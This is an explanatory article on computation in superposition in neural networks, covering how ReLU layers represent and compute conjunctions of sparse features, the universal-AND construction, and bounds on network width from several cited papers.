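# Computation in superposition and conjunctive features in language models

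## Features, superposition and what it takes to represent a conjunction

Computation in superposition happens when one layer of a neural network computes more new properties of the input than it has neurons, with the results sharing those neurons. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms that trained networks run. It is most relevant to language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. Many neurons in these models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. One explanation is that a network packs more properties into a layer than the layer has dimensions. That would explain how the network stores properties, but it must also combine them. The simplest combination is a conjunction, which is true only when two other properties are both true, such as when the word "bank" appears and the passage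 is about rivers. A related combination is the exclusive-or, or XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two is. Whether a layer can compute such combinations without first unpacking the properties depends on what it means for a layer to represent a property.

### Features as directions

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of d numbers, the activations, one for each neuron. The list is a vector h, a point in d-dimensional space. A ReLU layer takes the previous vector, forms one weighted sum per neuron, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum and replaces every negative result with zero:

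layer(h) = ReLU(Wh + w), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Here W is the table of weights and w is the list of biases. The ReLU is the only nonlinear step. Without it, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

A feature is a property of the input that the activations carry, such as "this text is in French". The features here are boolean: on (1) or off (0). The usual working hypothesis gives each feature its own direction in the space of activations, a vector φ, and takes the activations to be the sum of the directions of whatever features are on:

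h(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₘ(x)φₘ

To read feature i back, one takes the dot product of h with a readout vector, in the simplest case φᵢ itself. If all the directions are perpendicular and of length 1, this returns fᵢ exactly. But d dimensions have room for only d perpendicular directions. A layer that carries more features than that must let some directions overlap, and this is superposition. Reading along φᵢ then gives

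φᵢ·h = fᵢ + (the sum, over every other feature j that is on, of φᵢ·φⱼ)

The sum in brackets is interference. In high-dimensional spaces it can be small for a great many features at once, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. But it stays small only while few features are on together, so how many features a layer can represent depends on the sparsity s, the largest number of features that are on for any one input.

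*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates the tradeoff with three features in a plane. Their unit directions are 120° apart, so any two have dot product −1/2 and all three sum to zero. When only feature 1 is on, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Applying a ReLU to each gives 1, 0 and 0, which recovers all three features exactly from two numbers. When features 1 and 2 are on, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. After the ReLU, the two active features have half their correct values, but a threshold of 1/4 still identifies them. When all three are on, the directions cancel and h is the zero vector, just as when none are on, so no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

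Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie on perpendicular directions at 45° to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap.

### Why storage came first

Superposition was conjectured before it was observed. To test whether networks do it, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of sparse features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the result depended on how often each feature was absent. When features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs,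 with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Storage suited this purpose because the correct output is the input, so any difference between them measures interference. In the one exception, the network had to output the absolute value of each feature, and it too shared neurons among features. But a feature's absolute value depends only on that feature, whereas a conjunction depends on two, and the layer has to separate the right pair from everything else in the same neurons. Elhage and colleagues also conjectured that real networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones. If so, the smaller network has to perform the larger one's computations as well as store its features, and the toy models gave little indication of how. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) took up that question in *Mathematical Models of Computation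 in Superposition*. They observe that earlier models either did almost no computation or did part of it outside superposition.

### Three standards for "linearly represented"

Deciding whether a layer has computed a conjunction requires a standard for what counts as having it. Hänni and colleagues distinguish three such standards, and much of the later argument depends on which one an experiment has met.

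Weak linear representation is the most lenient definition. A layer with activations h(x) weakly represents a feature f if there is a vector r such that the dot product r·h(x) is larger for every input with f on than for every input with f off. This means a flat boundary separates the two sets of activations, but the gap between them can be arbitrarily small. Experimenters look for such a boundary when they train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that predicts a chosen property from a network's activations.

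ε-linear representation asks for the feature's value. There must be a readout vector r and a constant c such that

|r·h(x) + c − f(x)| < ε for every allowed input x

An *affine* readout is a weighted sum plus a constant. For any ε up to 1/2, this standard implies the weak one, because a threshold at 1/2 classifies every input correctly.

The toy models of storage used a different standard, ReLU-linear representation. Each feature has its own readout followed by a ReLU, and the length of the vector of errors across all features must be below ε *on average* over inputs. The ReLU makes this standard easier to meet than the affine one. In the 120° code with at most one feature on, it recovers every feature exactly, whereas an affine readout of feature 1 must be off by at least 1/6 on some input. The zero vector is the average of the three feature directions, so an affine readout of the empty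 input is the average of its readings for the three features. If those readings are the correct 1, 0 and 0, the empty input reads 1/3 instead of 0. Spreading this discrepancy evenly over the four inputs reduces the largest error to 1/6, which is the best an affine readout can do.

Averaging has a more serious effect on conjunctions, because it can hide their complete loss. Shi and colleagues describe a code that stores two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), and it fails only when both features are on. If each is on independently with probability 1%, that happens once in ten thousand inputs, and the average error is about 0.00014. This is an excellent code by the ReLU-linear standard, but the input with both features on produces h = 0, the same as the input with neither, so no later layer can recover the conjunction. That loss is worth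 accepting if the goal is only to store the features. Studying conjunctions requires getting the rare input right, which is a good reason to prefer a standard that holds on every input.

### Building on a representation

A further reason concerns what the next layer can do. Suppose affine readouts give the values of two features, a and b, to within ε. Let u be the sum of the two readings. A single neuron then computes the conjunction as ReLU(u − 1). With perfect readings, u − 1 is −1, 0 or 1 according to whether neither, one or both features are on, so the output is 0, 0 or 1. Imperfect readings shift u by less than 2ε, a ReLU never enlarges a shift, and so the result is right to within 2ε. Hänni and colleagues prove in outline that a small ReLU layer can always pass from ε-linear features to their AND and OR with some new error, and remark that a wider layer can keep the error from growing.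 For ε below 1/4, two neurons are enough to remove it altogether:

a AND b = [ReLU(u − 1 − 2ε) − ReLU(u − 2 + 2ε)] / (1 − 4ε)

This expression equals 0 for every u that one active feature can produce and 1 for every u that two can produce. It rises from 0 to 1 in the gap between these ranges, and a narrower gap makes the rise steeper.

Weak representation does not guarantee a gap between the inputs where a feature is on and those where it is off. For example, let the inputs be all points (x₁, x₂) in a square centred on zero, with a on when x₁ > 0 and b on when x₂ > 0. A straight line separates the on and off inputs for each feature. But the points (−δ, 1) and (δ, 1) lie on opposite sides of the line for a, however small δ is, and an accurate readout of the AND would have to jump from near 0 to near 1 between them. A layer with finite weights can change its output by at most a fixed multiple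 of the distance its input moves, so no layer of any width can compute the AND on this square with an error below 1/2 on every input.

Hänni and colleagues sketch that argument, but they state a stronger theorem, that two weakly represented features can have an AND that no ReLU layer makes even *separable*. Separability does not require a jump, and the stronger claim fails on this square. The expression x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals the smaller of the two coordinates, which is positive exactly when both features are on, and two neurons can compute it. The theorem does hold if the features treat their boundaries differently. Suppose b is on when x₂ ≥ 0. Then (0, 0) is an off-point of the AND with on-points (δ, 0) arbitrarily close to it, while (1/2, 0) is an on-point with off-points (1/2, −δ) arbitrarily close to it. A continuous readout that ranked every off-point below every on-point would need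 a lower value at (0, 0) than at (1/2, 0). But it would also have to rank the on-points near (0, 0) above the off-points near (1/2, 0), so by continuity its value at (0, 0) would have to be at least as high as at (1/2, 0). No continuous function can meet both requirements, so adding more ReLU layers does not help.

Such knife-edge cases are a mathematical extreme, since any experiment has finitely many inputs. But the difficulty with accuracy carries over to real networks. Exploiting a feature's narrow gap requires large weights, which also magnify interference.

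### Two features, four cells

The distinction between separating a conjunction and reading its value is clearest with two features and nothing else. Suppose that the layer merely adds them:

h = h₀ + aφ + bψ

There are four kinds of input, or cells: neither feature is on, only a is on, only b is on, or both are on. The table's fourth column lists the values of the best affine readout of the AND.

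| a | b | a AND b | (a + b)/2 − 1/4 | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 0 |

A threshold at 1/2 in the fourth column classifies the AND perfectly, although no neuron has computed it. The values themselves are wrong by 1/4 in every cell, and no other affine readout has a smaller worst error. The four activation vectors form a parallelogram, so any affine readout g obeys

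g(both) + g(neither) = g(a only) + g(b only)

If g errs by at most ε, the left side is at least 1 − 2ε and the right side is at most 2ε, so ε ≥ 1/4.

An error of a quarter is too large once a later layer has to build on the result. Suppose that layer needs the number of complete pairs, (a AND b) + (c AND d). Adding the two best affine readouts gives (a + b + c + d)/2 − 1/2, which is also the result for (a AND c) + (b AND d). The sum has lost the information about which features are paired, and without it the conjunctions are no longer represented.

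Superposition raises the smallest possible worst-case error for "1 and 2" from 1/4 to 3/8 in the 120° code with up to two features on. This is because the readout must also return 0 when feature 3 is on, and φ₃ points exactly opposite to φ₁ + φ₂. A single ReLU neuron can compute the conjunction exactly, since ReLU(−2φ₃·h − 1) equals 1 when features 1 and 2 are both on and 0 on every other allowed input. The neuron works directly on the two numbers in h, without first recovering the three features. This is not yet computation in superposition, because the three possible conjunctions would take three neurons. The network saves neurons only when many conjunctions share them, as in constructions for the universal AND, the task of computing the AND of every pair of features at once.

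Unlike AND, XOR cannot be classified linearly in the additive code. A linear classifier would have to place both single-feature cells above its threshold and the other two cells at or below it, which is impossible because the two pairs have equal sums by the parallelogram rule. A classifier for "a or b" gets every cell right except the one with both features, so the highest possible accuracy is 75% if the four cells hold equal numbers of inputs. No affine readout of XOR's value has a smaller worst-case error than the constant 1/2, which carries no information.

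### The interaction term

What the additive code lacks can be put in one quantity. For any response to the two features, whether the output of one neuron or a whole activation vector, the interaction term is

I = response(both) − response(a only) − response(b only) + response(neither)

The interaction term I is zero whenever the response merely adds the two features. A ReLU alone does not make it nonzero. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b) responds 0, 1, 1, 2 across the four cells, so I = 0, because a + b is never negative and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Lowering the bias to −1/2 changes the responses to 0, 1/2, 1/2, 3/2, which gives I = 1/2. At a bias of −1, the neuron is the exact AND gate used above, and I = 1. In neuroscience, a neuron with a nonzero interaction term for two variables is said to show nonlinear mixed selectivity.

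Any response to two boolean features splits exactly into an additive part and an interaction. Writing R for the response,

R(a, b) = R(0,0) + a[R(1,0) − R(0,0)] + b[R(0,1) − R(0,0)] + (a AND b)·I

because the product of a and b is 1 only when both are. Apply this to XOR itself, with responses 0, 1, 1, 0. The coefficients of a and b are 1, the interaction term is −2, and out comes the identity

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b)

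A layer that provides accurate readouts of a, b and their AND also provides XOR with no further nonlinear step, because XOR = a + b − 2·AND. If each of the three readouts is off by less than ε, the XOR is off by less than 4ε, so ε = 1/8 is enough to classify it correctly for every input. Even the best additive readout of the AND is not accurate enough, because substituting it into the identity gives a + b − (a + b − 1/2), which is 1/2 for every input.

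A linear probe can classify "a and b" perfectly even if the layer only carries a and b separately in an additive code, so perfect accuracy is little evidence that the layer represents the conjunction. Measuring how closely the probe's output matches the value of the AND (0 or 1) is more informative, but the additive code still sets a high baseline. When all four combinations of a and b are equally common, the readout (a + b)/2 − 1/4 explains two-thirds of the variance.

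XOR is the more informative target. When the four combinations of a and b are equally common, accuracy well above 75% on held-out inputs rules out a purely additive code, and so points to an interaction somewhere between the input and the layer. The combinations must be equally common because if only 4% of inputs have both features on, a classifier for "a or b" scores 96% on XOR without any interaction. Other variation in the activations does not raise the 75% limit, as long as it is distributed the same way in all four combinations. But if some third property of the text accompanies one combination, a probe can exceed 75% by detecting that property instead.

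A high probe score also doesn't measure how large the interaction is. If the interaction I has its own direction and the activations contain no noise, a probe can classify XOR perfectly whether I has length 0.01 or 1. To turn the smaller interaction into a readout of the AND's value, a later layer would have to multiply it by 100, which would also multiply any interference in the same direction.

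## One layer that computes the AND of every pair

A single neuron can compute the AND of two features exactly, as ReLU(a + b − 1). Hänni and colleagues introduced the universal-AND task (U-AND), in which one ReLU layer must compute the AND of every pair among m features when at most s of them are on. Each AND must have an affine readout accurate to within ε. The goal is to use as few neurons as possible.

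The readouts are directions along which later parts of a network could read an answer, so they do not count as neurons. Nobody supposes that a real network writes out every answer. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies trained networks on this task, treats its readout layer as a stand-in for later layers that need many of the ANDs. In the simplest version of the task, each feature arrives on its own input line, so only the outputs are in superposition.

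The naive solution gives each pair its own AND neuron. It makes no errors, but it takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons, which is 499,500 for 1,000 features and about 5 × 10¹¹ for a million. Nearly all of them output zero on any one input. If five of the 1,000 features are on, only ten pairs have both features on, so only ten neurons respond. Because so few pairs are on at once, many pairs can share neurons.

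### How pairs share neurons

Hänni and colleagues connect each feature to each neuron independently with probability p. Every connection has weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron therefore outputs 0 when at most one of its features is on, 1 when two are on, 2 when three are on, and so on. They read the AND of features k and l by averaging the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both.

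Such a neuron is an exact AND gate for k and l as long as its other features are off. But it is also an AND gate for every other pair of its features, so its output alone does not identify which pair is on. The average over all the neurons that k and l share identifies the pair much better, because any third feature connects to only a fraction p of those neurons and has little effect on the average.

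The size of the error depends on how many of the pair's two features are on. Let u be how many of a shared neuron's other features are on.

- If both k and l are on, the neuron outputs 1 + u. The correct answer is 1, so the error is the average of u over the shared neurons, which is (s − 2)p in expectation.
- If only one of them is on, the neuron outputs u. The correct answer is 0, and the expected error is (s − 1)p.
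- If neither is on, the neuron outputs ReLU(u − 1), so at least two other features must coincide on it to cause an error. The expected error is about s(s − 1)p²/2 when p is small.

All these errors are positive, so the readout never falls below the correct value. They also reduce the interaction term, which is 1 for a shared neuron when no other feature is on. If one of the neuron's other features is on, that feature cancels the bias, so the neuron adds k and l and the interaction term is 0. The interaction term in the averaged readout is therefore the fraction of shared neurons whose other features are all off.

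A smaller p reduces interference, but it also reduces the number of neurons that a pair shares, which averages p²d in a layer of d neurons. If p is 1/√d, the average is one, and more than a third of the pairs share no neurons.

### A layer with 10,000 neurons

Suppose there are 1,000 features, five of them active, and 10,000 neurons, with p = 0.05. Each neuron connects to about 50 features, and therefore to both features in about 1,250 pairs. About 25 neurons connect to both features in any given pair. A naive layer of the same width, with one neuron per pair, could compute the AND of only 2% of the 499,500 pairs.

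| Members of the pair that are on | Pairs in this state | Correct AND | Expected readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 494,515 | 0 | 0.02 |
| one | 4,975 | 0 | 0.20 |
| both | 10 | 1 | 1.15 |

An affine readout may include a constant. Subtracting 0.11 from every readout brings the largest expected error down from 0.20 to 0.09.

These are averages, and 25 neurons are too few to keep every pair's readout close to average. When one member of a pair is on, the uncorrected readout has a standard deviation of about 0.09 around its mean of 0.20. On a random input, about fifteen of the 4,975 half-complete pairs give a readout of 1/2 or more, outnumbering the ten complete pairs. Classification is much easier than reading the value, because a complete pair always gives at least 1. A threshold just below 1 would misclassify at least one pair on fewer than one random input in a thousand.

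The layer's error is much larger on the worst inputs than on random ones. For a typical pair with one member on, the four most damaging other features raise the readout from 0.20 to about 0.8. A few of the half-million pairs share six neurons or fewer, and for them the readout can exceed 1 when it should be 0. The best additive readout of the raw inputs is never wrong by more than 1/4, so this layer has a larger worst-case error than no layer. The layer does better on ordinary inputs because it gives nearly the right value for the 99% of pairs with neither member on, where the additive readout is off by 1/4. With three other features on, the layer's readout also has an expected interaction term of 0.86, whereas the additive readout has none.

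One could also describe each neuron as counting how many of its 50 features are on, beyond the first. That description would be better if the 50 features formed a natural family and later layers used the count. Describing the outputs as conjunctions in superposition makes more sense when the features on a neuron are unrelated and later layers read out particular pairs.

### From averages to a guarantee

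Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed s and a large enough m, some layer of width Õ(1/ε²) computes the AND of every pair to within ε on every input with at most s features on. The tilde means that the formula omits powers of log m, so the number of neurons grows only as a power of log m, while the number of pairs grows as m².

The proof sets p = (log m)²/√d. Each pair then shares about (log m)⁴ neurons, enough to make a large deviation from the average very unlikely. The error is at most of order s²(log m)²/√d when one or both features in the pair are on, and s³(log m)⁴/d when neither is. A width of (log m)⁸/ε² brings both below ε. The chance that a random layer fails on a given input shrinks faster than any power of 1/m, and there are fewer than mˢ inputs with exactly s features on. The sum of these chances over all such inputs therefore tends to zero, so at least one choice of connections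 works for every input.

At realistic sizes, however, the logarithms dominate. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. Dividing by ε² makes the width larger still. If the omitted constant is 1, the width exceeds the naive solution's 5 × 10¹¹ neurons for any ε below about 0.22. For 1,000 features, (log₂ m)⁸ is about 10⁸, or 200 times the number of pairs. The formula for p also breaks down at this scale, because with 10,000 neurons it gives 0.99, which would connect almost every feature to almost every neuron.

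Some of this is slack in the proof, since the separate error bounds would already allow (log m)⁴ in place of (log m)⁸. One can also set p to about ε/(2s), which makes the expected error small from the start. Each pair then needs on the order of s(log m)/ε shared neurons to keep the readout near its expectation on every input. The total width is of order s³(log m)/ε³, which has a single logarithm but a worse dependence on ε. Either way, the theorem shows how slowly the width can grow with m but gives no useful estimate for a layer of a particular size.

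### When the inputs are already in superposition

In the strict sense, computation in superposition also requires the input features to share dimensions. Suppose that they arrive as overlapping directions in d₀ dimensions. The layer can keep the same random connections. Each neuron now takes as its weight vector the sum of the directions of its features, so its total input is

(number of its features that are on) − 1 + interference

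This step folds the features' readouts into the weights of the same layer instead of unpacking the features first. But a neuron that connects to mp features also adds up the errors in mp readings. With random directions, each error is typically √(s/d₀), and the errors have random signs, so their total is about √(mps/d₀).

In the worked example, a neuron adds up about 50 readings. If the 1,000 features arrive in 500 dimensions, the interference is typically 0.7, nearly as large as the effect of one more active feature. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 25,000 dimensions, but 1,000 would be enough to give every feature its own. The construction therefore gains nothing from superposed inputs at this size.

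It does gain for much larger m. If the input dimension and the number of neurons are both d, and p is about 1/√d (ignoring logarithms), the interference stays small only when m is below about d^(3/2). The width d must therefore be at least about m^(2/3), which is less than m.

The paper by Hänni and colleagues gives inconsistent neuron counts for U-AND with superposed inputs. Its abstract gives Õ(m^(2/3)), but its theorem gives Õ(√m/ε²). The exponent 2/3 matches both the single-layer estimate above and the paper's later theorem about deep circuits, which need error-correcting layers between the computing layers. At a width of √m, each neuron would connect to about m^(3/4) features and have interference of about m^(1/8), which grows without limit as m increases. The proof sketch assumes that the layer behaves almost as it did with separate inputs, but it would not at that width. An appendix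 derives √m differently, but its condition on input interference cannot hold once the features clearly outnumber the dimensions.

Still, some layer can achieve √m. A corollary in the same paper uses a different kind of random weights and allows m to be any fixed power of d when exactly s features are on. So m^(2/3) is best understood as the width used by the 0/1 construction and the deep circuits, not as a lower limit for U-AND.

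Much of the overhead comes from sharing neurons, as a comparison with unshared neurons shows. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) store features in random directions and give every pair its own threshold unit, which outputs 0 or 1. Each unit then picks up interference from two readings instead of hundreds. Suppose k of m features are on, k grows much more slowly than m, and each threshold is midway between the values for one and two active members of the pair. Then about 8k log m dimensions are enough to make every output correct with high probability. For a million features with 20 on, their leading-order formula gives about 4,700 dimensions, but the layer that reads them would need 5 × 10¹¹ units, one for each pair.

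Li and colleagues also show that making the *expected number* of wrong outputs vanish takes 16k log m dimensions, twice as many as making almost every draw of directions and input free of errors. One badly misread feature can spoil many of the pairs that contain it, so rare bursts of errors keep the average high even when almost all draws have none. Tuning the threshold lowers the two requirements to 4k log m and 2k log m, respectively. Both standards are weaker than the guarantee of Hänni and colleagues, which covers every allowed input.

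### Conjunctions of more than two features

The same design extends to the AND of n features. The bias becomes −(n − 1), so a neuron responds only when at least n of its features are on, and the readout averages the neurons that connect to all n. Since a group of n features shares only pⁿd neurons, p must be larger. Hänni and colleagues set it at (log m)²/d^(1/n).

A larger p means more interference. In the layer with 10,000 neurons, keeping 25 shared neurons for each of the 166 million triples would require p = 0.136. When two members of a triple are on along with three other features, the readout would average 0.41 instead of 0. In general the error is about p times the number of other active features, so the width of this construction has to grow roughly as 1/εⁿ. The paper's lemma gives Õ(n/ε²), which its proof sketch does not support for n above 2. The difference does not affect the growth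 with m when n and ε are fixed, but it means that reading large conjunctions accurately requires a very wide layer.

Conjunctions of several sizes together are enough to express any boolean function of a few features, because every such function is a weighted sum of ANDs plus a constant. For example, "at least two of a, b and c" is

(a AND b) + (a AND c) + (b AND c) − 2(a AND b AND c)

Each output of an L-layer circuit of two-input gates depends on at most 2ᴸ features. Hänni and colleagues therefore replace the L successive steps with a single layer. It contains one block of neurons for each conjunction size from 2 to 2ᴸ, and they read the circuit's outputs from all the blocks at once.

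The method suits only shallow circuits, since the number of blocks doubles with each extra layer and the readout errors grow. For example, a two-layer circuit can compute whether an odd number of four features are on. Written as a sum of single features and ANDs, this function has coefficients whose absolute values add up to 40, so an error of 1/80 in each feature and AND could add up to 1/2 and leave the answer undecided.

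### Random layers already make every AND readable

The construction above chooses its connections at random, but every weight is 0 or 1 and every bias is −1. Hänni and colleagues show that these fixed values are unnecessary. They draw all the weights from a normal distribution centred on zero, as in a network before training, and set the biases to zero. With separate inputs and a width of order 1/ε², again ignoring logarithms, the AND of every pair has a readout accurate to within ε.

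The readout for features k and l multiplies each neuron's output by +η if the two features enter that neuron with weights of the same sign, and by −η if the signs are opposite. The constant η is the same for all neurons.

The interaction term explains why this works. Write z for what the other active features contribute to a neuron. Its interaction term for k and l is

I = ReLU(x + y + z) − ReLU(x + z) − ReLU(y + z) + ReLU(z)

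Because the slope of a ReLU never decreases, I ≥ 0 when x and y have the same sign and I ≤ 0 when they have opposite signs. With x = 1, y = 1 and z = −1, the neuron is an AND gate, and I = 1. With x = 1, y = −1 and z = 0, it responds only to "k and not l", and I = −1. The second neuron also carries information about the AND, but with the opposite sign. The readout reverses that sign, so the interactions of all the neurons add rather than cancel.

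If feature l is off, y has no effect on the neuron's output but still helps set the sign of the readout weight. Since y is as likely to be positive as negative, the contributions average to zero. The same argument applies when k is off. The expected readout is therefore zero unless both features are on, when it is ηd times the average size of I. Choosing η to make this product 1 gives the AND.

The proof relies on the activation function being nonlinear and on the readout weight changing sign whenever x or y does, but not on the ReLU or the exact form of the readout. For example, a squaring neuron's response to both features contains the product 2xy, and a readout weight of xy picks it out in the same way.

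This reduces accuracy in the layer with 10,000 neurons. With five features on and weights of variance 1, the average size of I is only about 0.12, because most neurons receive an input too far from zero for the two features to move it across the bend in the ReLU. The readout then has random errors with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The 0/1 construction has comparable errors for pairs with one feature on, but much smaller errors for pairs with neither on, where its readouts average 0.02 with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

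The rigorous version of the theorem also covers inputs in superposition if the overlaps between feature directions are small. It requires all input vectors to have nearly the same length. Otherwise, the correct η would vary between inputs, because more active features make z larger and the interaction rarer. A readout scaled for five active features would return about 1.9 instead of 1 if only k and l were on. Hänni and colleagues can drop the equal-length condition by adding two layers that bring the inputs to a common length.

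A linear probe may therefore find an accurate AND in a layer that never learned to compute it, which makes it harder to infer a network's circuits from the conjunctions a probe can read. The random-layer theorem also makes the construction more realistic, since training would not have to discover the hidden weights. But a later layer would still have to learn the readout, and Shi and colleagues point out that none of the formal constructions guarantees that gradient training will find its weights. Experiments are needed to test whether it does in small networks.

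Hänni and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their features are boolean, while those of a real network may take several values or vary continuously. They chose ε-linear representation as the standard for both inputs and outputs, but later evidence could favour a nonlinear one. They also assume that few features are on at once, and they leave open whether a significant fraction of features in practice are sparse. The 0/1 construction depends heavily on that assumption. If 50 features were on in the worked example rather than five, the expected readout for a pair with one member on would be 2.45 instead of the correct 0.

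## How wide the network must be, and how errors are kept from growing

A layer can store exponentially more features than it has dimensions, but it cannot compute nearly as many. The U-AND layer hides this difference because it computes the same ANDs whatever the rest of the network needs, and because its readouts are not counted in its size. A network that has to compute particular conjunctions and pass them to another layer must also encode which conjunctions they are. This takes more parameters, and therefore more neurons.

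### The cost of storage

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the claim that activations are a sum of feature directions from the claim, usually made with it, that a linear readout can recover each feature's value from that sum. Linear readouts work on every input with at most s features on if every pair of directions has an overlap below ε/s, because the interference from s features then stays below ε.

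Random directions can keep the interference between features small. In d dimensions, the largest overlap among m random unit directions is about 2√(log m/d), so keeping the total interference from s active features below ε takes a width of about 4s² log m/ε². With five features active and ε = 1/4, a million features need about 22,000 dimensions. A trillion features need only about 44,000, because doubling the width squares the number of features that fit.

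The factor s² is nearly unavoidable with linear readouts. Garg and colleagues prove that the width d must be at least of order s² log(m/s)/log s, even if each feature's readout vector can differ from its direction. This difference allows two features to have strongly overlapping directions, as long as each direction is nearly perpendicular to the other feature's readout vector. The proof considers the matrix of products between all readout vectors and all directions, which should have ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere, but has rank at most d. By a theorem of Alon's, any large enough group of features must then contain a pair with a sizeable product. There are enough of these pairs that some readout picks up interference from at least 2s other features. At least s of those features shift the readout in the same direction, and turning them on together makes the error too large.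 Adding a bias and an activation function to each readout does not help much.

A decoder needs fewer dimensions, only about s log(m/s), if it searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that would reproduce the activations. This is a classical result in compressed sensing. A single ReLU layer cannot run that search in general, so the figure for linear decoding is a better guide to what the next layer can use. With either decoder, the number of features the layer can store grows exponentially with its number of dimensions if s is fixed.

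### Counting the possible tasks

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that computing with features takes a much wider network than representing them. In its task, the network must output the AND of each pair in a list of m′ pairs of features, in order. The same architecture must work for every possible list, but its parameters can differ for each one.

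The proof counts lists. Even if the m′ pairs are fixed and only their order varies, there are m′! lists. Any two of them give different outputs on some input, so they need different parameters. Since B bits can take only 2ᴮ values, the parameters need at least

log₂(m′!) ≈ m′(log₂ m′ − 1.44) bits

For a million ANDs, this comes to 18.5 million bits. The argument does not depend on how the network works, so it holds for any activation function and any pattern of connections, whether or not the features are in superposition.

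To convert bits into neurons, suppose each layer has d neurons and therefore d² weights. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, d must grow at least as fast as √(m′ log m′). With two layers of 8-bit weights, a million ANDs need at least 1,100 neurons per layer, and 10,000 neurons per layer can compute at most 65 million ANDs. By the estimate for random directions, 10,000 dimensions could *store* about 10¹⁷ features with two on and ε = 1/4. The bound requires fixed precision because a single weight with unlimited precision could encode the whole list.

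The limit remains even if the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. To prove this, Adler and Shavit keep only lists whose correct outputs differ from one another on more than twice that fraction of inputs, so the network's outputs still identify the list, as an error-correcting code lets a damaged message be recovered. A random input with two features on usually completes none of the listed pairs, so a network that always output zeros would almost always be right on random inputs. Adler and Shavit therefore use m′ inputs, each of which completes exactly one listed pair.

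The bound applies to most lists in a large family, but not to every list, because a regular list may have a short description. It limits the range of functions that an architecture could learn, so it does not apply directly to a trained language model, which computes only one function. Adler and Shavit suggest that one might extend the bound to language models by showing that training on differently shuffled texts gives sufficiently different functions, but they do not attempt a proof.

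Much of the bound also comes from fixing the order of the outputs. If the network may output the ANDs in any order, the minimum for error-free computation falls to about m′ log₂(P/m′) bits, where P is the number of possible pairs. With errors allowed, the proven minimum is only of order m′. The unordered bound may suit a layer inside a trained network better, because the ANDs can be assigned to directions in any way, as long as later layers use the same assignment.

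### Why the universal AND needs fewer neurons

The unordered formula also explains why a U-AND layer can be so narrow. If the list contains every pair, then P/m′ = 1 and its logarithm is zero. There is only one universal AND, so the counting argument sets no minimum number of parameters.

A network still has to select the ANDs it uses from that layer, and it does this through readouts, which each have one entry per neuron. In the earlier example with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, the readouts for all 499,500 pairs have about 5 billion entries, fifty times as many as the weights between two layers of 10,000 neurons. These entries have ample room for the information in an ordered list, but they do not count towards the width. If the network instead has to pack the selected results back into d neurons for the next layer, the information in the list must fit into a few d × d tables of weights.

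The widths in the table below omit constant factors.

| Task | How the results are read | Features on at once | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store m features | a linear readout for each | at most s | s² log m is enough |
| Store m features | a search for sparse values | at most s | s log(m/s) is enough |
| AND of every pair among m separate inputs | an affine readout for each pair, not counted | fixed s | a power of log m, divided by ε² |
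| Any ordered list of m′ ANDs | packed into d neurons for the next layer | at most 2 | at least √(m′ log m′); √m′ log m′ is enough |

### A network that nearly reaches the limit

The upper figure in the last row comes from an explicit construction by Adler and Shavit, which uses a constant number of layers and makes no errors. Each feature has a random set of about log m neurons, and turning the feature on adds 1 to each of them. Averaging the values of these neurons recovers the feature. If the feature is off, the average is small because its set overlaps only slightly with those of the active features.

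For each AND on the list, the construction draws a new random set of about log m′ neurons and connects both inputs to every neuron in the set. With a bias of −1, these neurons respond only when both inputs are on. Another set of weights averages their outputs and writes the result into a new random code for the next layer. The U-AND layer instead gives each *input* a random set and relies on chance overlaps between the sets to form the pairs.

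Adler and Shavit fold the readouts into the weights, as in the U-AND layer with superposed inputs, so the network never computes a separate value for each of the m features. They could not apply a ReLU to those values anyway, because this would take one neuron per feature.

Features that appear in many ANDs can cause errors. A feature that appears in t of them connects to about t log m′ neurons. If two such features are on together, they share about (t log m′)²/d neurons by chance, and each shared neuron looks like a completed AND. At a width d of √m′ log m′, the number of these false signals stays near log m′ as long as t is at most m′^(1/4), which is about 31 for a million ANDs. If t is larger, the false signals can overwhelm the correct ones.

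Adler and Shavit therefore treat these features separately. Since m′ ANDs have only 2m′ inputs, at most 2m′^(3/4) features can appear in more than m′^(1/4) of them. For a million ANDs, this is about 63,000 features, few enough for each to have one reusable random set of neurons, as in U-AND. If every such feature connects to each neuron with probability m′^(−1/4), any two still share about log m′ neurons. ANDs that combine a frequently used feature with a rarely used one need a third method, which includes a gate that detects when two frequently used features are on together.

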